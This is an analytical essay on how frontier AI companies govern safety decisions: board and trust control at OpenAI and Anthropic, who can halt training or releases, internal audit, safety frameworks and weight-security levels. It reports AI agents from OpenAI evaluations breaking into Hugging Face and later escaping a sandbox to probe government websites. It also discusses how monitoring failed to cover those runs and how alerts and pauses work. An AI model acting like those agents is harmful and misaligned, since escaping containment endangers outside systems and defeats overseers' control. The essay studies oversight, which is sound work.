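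In summer 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs when a model is safe to release, did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. SB 53's penalties apply to this document, which Not For Private Gain describes as narrower and weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For example, it largely leaves out models that only employees use, and it does not repeat the promise to stop development when a model reaches the highest danger level. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

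OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but the committee's role before the break-in is also unclear. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the models. If nobody had, the committee could not have used its power to intervene when outsiders most needed it.

### Two directors out of eleven

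Until September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the PBC's. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards in July, each run a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. He joined the SSC and attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics published a year after the restructuring, notes that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline in the California memorandum. It calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The Foundation presents him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards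 are adequate, and says that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance.

Both accounts can be true. The timing is weak evidence of how Christiano will vote, and few people know more about the subject than he does. But the appointment deprives the public of some of his help, because he also advises the US government's AI testing centre and now recuses himself from all model evaluations there.

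Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve the PBC, so the company still has the advantage in a vote. Kolter and Christiano, the other two, need four of the nine to reach a majority of six. They have more influence on the SSC, which is smaller and has a power of its own.

Several of the nine have further interests in OpenAI's growth. *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on documents from the Musk case, describes a $20bn contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs one of OpenAI's business partners. Altman also holds stakes worth more than $2bn in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing.

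Directors who own shares could lose money personally if a model is delayed for a long time, on top of any loss to the company. They must ignore this when they decide on safety, because they are required to consider only the mission, but no outsider can check whether they do. Owning shares does not prove that any director put them ahead of the mission, and a director can abstain. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 terms protect the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

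*OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dropping references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. But Not For Private Gain, which is no less critical of the company, found no change to the mission since then and rated that commitment as kept.

### A rich controller without staff

The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200bn in September 2026. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1bn over the following year, about 0.5% of the stake's September value. US law would require a private foundation to spend about 5%. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations. It had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff helps the SSC or the board oversee the PBC.

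Lack of money cannot explain this. Forty specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $20m, or 2% of the planned grants. OpenAI has not published the agreement under which the Foundation can borrow the PBC's employees. Those employees would be a poor substitute in any case, because their careers depend on the managers whose decisions they would be examining.

Taylor described the Foundation's job differently when he testified. He called the PBC the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It could be reasonable for the company to do the safety work and the committee to review it, but part-time directors without staff can review only what the company chooses to show them. If *OpenAI Report Card* is right that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, the company's own capacity for safety work has also shrunk.

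Outsiders can verify very little. Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments from the restructuring and rated each one:

| Rating in September 2026 | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Too early to tell | 2 |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that no public information contradicts OpenAI's compliance. The critics had to take compliance on trust for eight of the 20 commitments, including the regular meetings with the California attorney general. They doubted OpenAI's compliance with three, which cover the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, the resources for the nonprofit and the independence of the PBC's directors. It was too early to judge two others, but Christiano's appointment has since settled one of them.

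The other was the annual public report on progress towards the mission. OpenAI had not published one by September, a month before the first anniversary of the restructuring. Such a report could show which models the SSC delayed, for how long and at whose request, but the memorandum leaves the contents largely to the company. The attorneys general can find out more. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. It will be the first real test of whether state supervision works when something goes wrong.

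### Anthropic's trust and its empty seats

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been slow to use its main power, choosing directors. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust could elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. By then it had chosen one, the software executive Jay Kreps. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, on 14 April, according to Popular AI.

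By then the board had seven seats, and Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's choices a majority for the first time, about 17 months after the schedule allowed it. The majority ended a few weeks later, when Kreps resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. The vacancy left three directors on each side, with the chief executive holding the tie-break. The trust's directors therefore held a majority for little more than one of the 23 months to October 2026.

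Good directors are hard to find. Many candidates have conflicts of interest, and loops presumes that Kreps left because of one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic blocked any candidate, but a board seat gives the trustees no influence until they fill it.

The trust has had trouble keeping its members too. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October: Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Stubbs. Only Shah, the chair, was one of the original five. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

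Cuéllar's move weakens the claim that trustees have no financial interest in the company. They hold no shares, but a trustee who hopes for an executive job there has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer one. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. A simple way to remove the doubt would be to bar trustees from working for Anthropic for some years after they leave the trust.

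Withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public was probably Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint up to then. The trustees may have contributed to the decision, since they advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks, but they could not have imposed it. When Anthropic announced the decision on 7 April 2026, the trust had elected three of the six directors, one short of a majority. Narasimhan joined the board a week later.

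Outsiders also disagree about what the trust may do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The certificate of incorporation gives the trust no such right, though the trust's unpublished agreement might. loops also found signs of a second unpublished agreement, on voting, which might restrict which directors the trust can choose. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule on whether the board decides if a dangerous model is released.

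Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in late October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust elected. If the trustees directly influence how Anthropic handles danger, they most likely do so through this committee, though neither man comes from AI research.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The trust kept its right to elect four directors, but the listing changed whose money the company uses. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn from the sale and that several of its suppliers bought shares. Google paid about $10bn. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, paid about $1bn.

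These suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic without a vote. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30bn of funding to revenue targets. Interest on Broadcom's loans is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42bn at 9%, it would owe about $84bn after eight years. Even directors with no conflicts of interest could find it very hard to afford a six-month delay to a model, because Anthropic would lose the model's sales and might miss a revenue target while its debt kept growing.

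The cash from the listing helps for a while. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131bn before the sale and about $248bn after it, which is less than a third of the roughly $800bn he estimates it has promised to spend on computing. Early signs are better than these figures suggest, because by the end of November the company had delayed training its next model, though this may be due more to the founders than to the trust.

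OpenAI is also moving towards a listing and filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to AP (2026). Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing.

A stock market listing could make the Foundation more independent. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI's shares, so if halting a release cut the share price by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10bn, ten times what it plans to give in grants in a year. Once the shares trade publicly, it could sell half of them and invest the money elsewhere, which would halve that loss without weakening its right to choose directors.

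### Companies that foundations own

Nonprofits have controlled large companies for a century, particularly in Denmark, where foundations control Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Economists might expect such companies to do badly, because the people in charge cannot keep the profits. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent decades testing whether they do.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well on share returns, accounting profits and market value. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrow less and replace their managers less often than others.

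*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) examined more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. It scored each foundation on "managerial distance", meaning how separate its leadership is from the company's. Companies at a greater distance from their foundations were more profitable. This is only a correlation, and successful companies might simply find it easier to keep the two separate. But it counts against the usual argument for shared directors, that they supervise the company better because they know the business.

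The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after a dispute with the foundation. The foundation's own chair took over the company's board, and no staff revolt reversed the change. The foundation's complaint was that the board had reacted too slowly to competitors, so it used its control to make the company move faster.

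These findings carry over to AI only in part. They show that a company can prosper for decades without owners who profit from it, so a frontier host without such owners would not necessarily fall behind. They do not show that it would be safer, because the studies measured profit, debt and survival rather than harm to other people. Founders also tended to give foundations companies that were already successful. Most of those companies could fund themselves from their earnings, whereas a frontier host needs new capital almost every year. Of the Danish results, the one on managerial distance is the most useful for designing a host, since it concerns how to supervise a company rather than how to finance one.

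### When control fails

The cases point to five weaknesses, any of which can leave a controller with powers it cannot use.

| Weakness | Where it has appeared | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directors | Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 also sit on the PBC's board | A majority with no post at the host or stake in its suppliers |
| No staff | The Foundation has no known oversight staff | Specialists whom the controller hires and pays |
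| No information | OpenAI's 2023 board reportedly learned of ChatGPT from Twitter | Test results and incident reports direct from the people who write them |
| No money of its own | DeepMind relied on Google; the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock | Several years' running costs in cash or unrelated investments |
| Rules that others can amend | A large enough majority of stockholders can change Anthropic's trust | Published terms that need the controller's or a public official's consent to change |

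The weaknesses compound. Suppose a controller stops a dangerous release only if it hears of the danger in time, has staff who can judge it, has directors willing to act, and gets the host to obey. If each step independently has an 80% chance of success, all four succeed 41% of the time. Perfect legal powers would guarantee the last step but raise the total only to 51%. If the chance of hearing in time were 40%, the total would be 26% even with perfect powers, and improving the flow of information would help more than any new legal right. The percentages are invented, but OpenAI looks rather like the last example, with strong written powers and weak arrangements for finding out when to use them. At Anthropic, the first priorities would be to fill the empty seats and publish the trust's terms.

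Money is the hardest of the five to correct. A controller with plenty of cash can stop a release and pay its own staff, but it cannot replace tens of billions of dollars if investors withdraw from the host. The best protection is for the host to borrow less and refuse funding that depends on revenue targets, and it has to do this years before any dispute.

Even a controller without these weaknesses needs enough of the host's employees to accept its decisions. The 2023 directors lacked that support, partly because they gave so few reasons. A controller gives employees a reason to stay if it states in advance which dangers would make it halt a release and explains its decisions when it acts.

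## Deciding who inside the host can stop work

A training run continues around the clock, but boards and trusts meet only occasionally, so employees make most decisions about stopping work. They need to know beforehand which of them have the authority to make these decisions. Five decisions each need a named owner: whether to start a training run, continue after a warning, let staff use a model, release it, or share a hazardous finding.

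Who has the power to stop a run affects how much risk the host accepts before stopping. Suppose that pausing a run for a day costs the invented host in the earlier example $2m. A manager who counts only the $2bn the host would lose in a disaster should pause if the chance of causing one that day is above 1 in 1,000. A manager who also counts the $50bn outsiders would lose should pause if the chance is above 1 in 26,000. A team leader whose bonus depends on the launch date may want stronger evidence of danger than either manager would. So the power to stop should belong to people whose pay and deadlines do not depend on the run.

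### Who holds which power

A host could divide the powers like this:

| Decision | Who proposes it | Who can veto it | Who hears of it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Head of research | Heads of safety and security; board safety committee | Internal audit | Expected abilities, safeguards, results that would stop the run |
| Continue after a warning | Team in charge of the run | The safety or security officer on duty | Head of safety at once; board committee if the cause stays unclear | Time of the alert, who judged it, the evidence for carrying on |
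| Use a model internally | Team that wants to use it | Head of safety | Everyone who will use it | Tests, the model's permissions, known faults |
| Release a model | Head of product | Head of safety; board safety committee | Regulators and outside evaluators | Remaining risk, who accepted it and why |
| Share a hazardous finding | Researcher who made it | Head of security | People who can fix the flaw; government | Everyone with access, and when each person learned of it |

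The chief executive chooses among the options that nobody has vetoed. Only the board's safety committee can overturn a veto, because a veto that the chief executive could overturn would amount to advice.

Starting a training run deserves more scrutiny than it used to get, because models can now do harm before training ends. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments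 that aviation and nuclear engineers use to show that a system is safe enough, but OpenAI treats that as a distant goal because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve.

The research team knows enough to write a safety case, but someone outside the team should decide whether it is good enough. Before the run starts, the team should also write down which results would stop it, because after a month of expensive training people can talk themselves into accepting almost any ambiguous result.

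Once a run is under way, it matters what happens when nobody is sure whether to stop it. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents from those evaluations later broke into Hugging Face. The responders had treated continuing as the default, so anyone who wanted to stop had to justify it.

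OpenAI has since reversed this for its most serious alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can then halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

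The new rule is much better but still has weaknesses. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting the activity, so about an hour could pass before anyone stops it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, or roughly 350 an hour. When several teams get the same alert, each may wait for another to act, so one officer on duty should be responsible for pausing the work. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which gives teams a reason to ask for exemptions.

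A host should also require a signature from the head of safety before any team runs a capable model unmonitored, and the approval should expire after a few weeks. Before the break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. It did not monitor every evaluation in which a model could use tools, and its monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the attack.

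Internal use and release need separate approvals because they expose people to different dangers. An employee may give a model access to private code and training systems, while a public release lets millions of strangers use it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview covered internal use, and it missed problems that appeared later. An approval for internal use should therefore specify when the owner will review it again and which new permissions, such as access to the open internet, require a new decision.

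### Sharing a hazardous finding

Neither a researcher's desire for credit nor the company's desire for publicity is a good reason to publish a serious flaw before defenders can act, since publishing it also informs attackers.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to one product cannot remove them. The companies told the US government promptly and worked out with officials how much to make public and when.

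Anthropic and OpenAI have limited who can see the encryption flaws their models found, and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In their statement, they do not name the affected algorithms, but they tell people to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards based on different mathematics and designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

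Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The two cases suggest a rule that a host could write down in advance. The host would publish a flaw in full if nobody relies on the broken system, and would otherwise tell only those who can fix it until users have had time to switch.

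Withholding a finding keeps it secret only for a limited time, however. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third company or a foreign government could do the same. Whoever decides to withhold a finding should also set a date to reconsider, and publish earlier if somebody else appears to have found it.

The host must also decide which outsiders to consult. The US National Security Agency protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so its preferred timetable may not suit users abroad. On 2 December it called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

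A record of who knows the secret helps trace leaks and can deter employees from profiting from what they know. Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price rose by about 3% around the time of the joint statement before falling back the same day. An employee who knew whether the weaknesses affected Bitcoin could have made money by trading it. Anyone on the access list should therefore agree not to trade assets that the finding could affect.

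### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) applies this arrangement to AI companies. The first line is research and product managers, who are responsible for the risk because they decide what to build and can change it. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set rules, give advice and challenge the managers' decisions. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board.

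Suppose a team wants to run a new model in a sandbox. The team's manager is responsible for making the sandbox secure. A risk specialist asks which attacks the team has tried and refuses permission if the answer is unconvincing. Some months later, an internal auditor takes a sample of past approvals and checks whether the tests happened, whether they covered what the specialist asked for, and whether anyone ignored a refusal. The auditor can do this without being better at attacking sandboxes than the people who ran the tests.

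Schuett argues that the model can expose risks that nobody has taken responsibility for and help a board supervise managers. He concedes that there is little good evidence that it works, and that banks were using it before the 2008 financial crisis. In a second article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he adds that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, but that senior managers might come to control the auditors.

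That last danger can defeat the whole arrangement. Suppose each line independently fails to stop a bad decision one time in five. All three then fail together 0.8% of the time. But suppose that in one case in ten the chief executive badly wants a project to go ahead, and everyone who reports to the chief executive keeps quiet. If all three lines report to the chief executive, a bad decision gets through 10.7% of the time. Adding a fourth team under the same chief executive would reduce that only to 10.1%. Having internal audit answer to the board instead, so that it does not keep quiet, would reduce it to 2.7%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a host gains little from adding safety teams that share a boss.

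An auditor's independence depends on who can hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit. All three powers should belong to the board's safety committee, regardless of the formal reporting line. The head of safety can remain a manager under the chief executive, since someone who works closely with the researchers will hear of problems sooner, but dismissing them should require the committee's consent. Signatories of the White House Accord must form an internal team by the end of December 2026, and that team will need the same protection to function as a third line.

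OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, was responsible both for assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and for designing ways to contain them, so it was partly judging its own work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

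The accounts agree that separate people now lead the work on each danger, but disagree about whether a team still brings that work together. Such a team matters because a model that is only moderately good at hacking may be much more dangerous if it is also good at hiding what it does, and specialists who each study one ability could miss this.

### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework is supposed to settle difficult questions before a model exists, such as which tests would reveal a dangerous ability and who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. METR found that such frameworks also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards are inadequate.

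A poor test score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers did not find the right way to bring it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of one round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. The company has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This reverses the burden of proof, much as the 30-minute rule does for alerts.

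OpenAI applied this approach to its model Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A High model can make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model can create new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

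Internal tests over a few days showed a large improvement in Astra's hacking ability. On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

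On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the company's first model at that level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The framework made a difference here, because a test result led within days to restrictions that delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money. But it did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain calls the measures that followed, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights, improvised. Managers who wanted to resume training could therefore help decide what safeguards would be enough to resume it. They may have required too little. According to Ruiz in *Did OpenAI lose control?*,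 OpenAI paused training again in September after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites.

Vague wording can cause similar trouble at the lower level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists what each High rating triggers. A High rating for hacking ability triggers stronger security, protection against misuse in public releases and "probably" safeguards against misalignment when a company uses the model widely internally. That "probably" became important in early 2026, when critics claimed that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken California's law because they thought the framework required the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI held that it required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A framework should be worded so that two people with the same test results agree on what happens next.

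### Three companies' frameworks

*All the lab's AI safety plans* compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three frameworks tie safeguards to dangerous abilities, but they differ more in who makes the decisions.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds, each with a required level of safeguards | Critical capability levels, with alert thresholds to give early warning | High and Critical |
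| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; high-risk cases go to the board and the LTBT | One or more internal councils approve a response plan | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; the SSC oversees |
| Exception for rivals' behaviour | May lower safeguards if a rival creates serious risk without them, but must acknowledge the overall danger and press for regulation | May make its measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones | May adjust after confirming that the risk has changed and saying so publicly, but must stay more protective than the rival |

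Anthropic's version gives an outsider the clearest idea of whom to hold responsible, because it names two posts. Google DeepMind's refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gives three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so if a response plan failed, each council could say another had approved it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders accept or reject them, so the group has no veto. The SSC's power to halt a release is the main check on those leaders.

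The exceptions all respond to a real problem, since in the racing model described earlier, a team that takes every precaution achieves nothing if a reckless rival always wins. But if each company may relax when another does, one company's decision can lead the rest to follow. OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the three on this point. They require it to stay safer than its rival and explain itself in public, so it cannot simply copy the worst behaviour in the industry, although OpenAI still judges for itself whether it has met them.

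The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also drops an earlier promise to stop training if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic still delayed training its next model in November, but its leaders could have decided otherwise. An employee who wants to halt a training run can no longer cite a rule that requires it and has to persuade those leaders instead.

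### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is the document that California can enforce with fines. Besides the omissions already described, on internal use and on stopping development, Not For Private Gain identified two differences from the older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards, but the new framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. The Preparedness Framework also makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, while the new framework does not assign the group those jobs.

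The second difference matters most for the right to stop work. The Frontier Governance Framework allows that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but does not specify who approves it. It makes an American and an Irish subsidiary responsible for obeying the law, and cites an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more about who decides on deployment. The most useful details about decision rights are therefore in a document that OpenAI did not write to satisfy the law.

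The new Frontier Governance Framework covers more kinds of harm than the Preparedness Framework, but its promises about what the company will do are weaker, so critics who call it narrower and weaker overall are only partly right. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1bn in losses. It has separate categories for loss of control, which includes a tier for models that can reliably evade monitoring, and for the manipulation of public opinion, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

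OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Having two documents is reasonable, because a company that faced a fine for every unkept promise might promise less, and a more ambitious voluntary policy could do some good. But employees may disagree about which document to follow when a deadline is close. The simplest remedy would be to copy the decision rights from the voluntary framework into the enforceable one.

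Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By late September the company was working on a framework for its safety documents on training runs. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. This is an improvement on a framework that concentrates on release.

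Under the May framework, several senior staff can propose changes, including the chief information security officer and the head of safety systems. The legal department runs the process and presents important changes to the SSC "for oversight", which leaves it unclear whether the committee can reject them. Lawyers are well placed to judge what the law requires, but a committee that can halt releases should also have to approve any change to the rules for halting them.

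### What lets staff raise an alarm

The people with formal vetoes will miss some dangers. An engineer who repairs a crashed server may be the first to see that AI agents have been using it to exchange messages. The engineer needs a way to reach someone who can stop the work, even if their manager thinks the problem is trivial.

Employees usually raise concerns through their managers, so a host also needs a reporting route that bypasses them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Internal audit is a good place to receive such reports if it answers to the board, because its staff can then check the facts without the permission of the managers involved. The auditor should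 tell the employee the outcome so that the employee can decide whether to take the matter further.

Employees also need protection from retaliation. California's law mainly protects those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, but a host can use its own policy to extend the same protection to everyone, including contractors. Retaliation includes dismissal and subtler acts, such as removing someone's access to computing power or leaving them out of decision-making meetings. Internal audit could check what happened to the careers of people who raised concerns a year earlier.

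Secrecy agreements can silence people even after they leave. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from these terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised not to use such agreements in a way that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

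A host still has legitimate secrets. An employee who published the cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 could have harmed many people. The agreement should therefore forbid staff to publish weights, security details and dangerous findings, but let them describe any of these to the board, a regulator or a court. It should also let them criticise the company's decisions in public, as long as they leave out the technical details.

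### Resignations and dismissals

Employees who think internal warnings have failed may resign and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

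By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The August pause supports OpenAI's claim that it sometimes slows down. Robinson's complaint is harder to check from outside, but he was well placed to see whether the company's safety reports matched its practice.

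Resignations draw attention to a problem, but they also remove the people most likely to object to the next one. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies might find it harder to recruit and might change course, but the second line would lose its most sceptical members first. Staying makes more sense for someone who holds a veto or can reach the board than for someone whose warnings go only to managers who have already rejected them.

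Disputes over dismissals are harder to judge, because a company can have both a legitimate reason and a bad one. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He says he gave outside researchers a safety document with the sensitive parts removed, as was common at the company. He also says he had earlier received a warning for sending directors a memo about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI says the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

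Outsiders who have only the two accounts cannot settle a dispute like this. A board committee could, if it had to review every dismissal of an employee who had recently raised a safety concern before the dismissal took effect. The committee would see the evidence of the leak, the original memo and how the company had treated other people who shared similar documents. The host could suspend the employee's access to its systems during the review to protect its secrets.

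## Choosing a security level and reaching it

A veto over a release has no effect on someone who has already copied the weights. To protect the weights, a host first has to decide how strong an attacker it wants to stop, because each higher level of security costs more money and slows research.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of which security level to choose uses the scale introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report draws on a study of past attacks and interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software and stolen passwords to bribing employees, compromising suppliers and staging armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these against real targets.

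The researchers then divided attackers into five classes by their resources. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. Each security level is meant to stop one class of attacker, so a defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attacker could use the method it blocks. For example, eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a host aiming for SL3 does not need to defend against them.

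| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures that set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic access controls, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, with every copy tracked; encryption; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of defence |
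| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of the weights while a chip is using them; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection; supervised access for everyone; only exceptionally reliable suppliers; eight layers |

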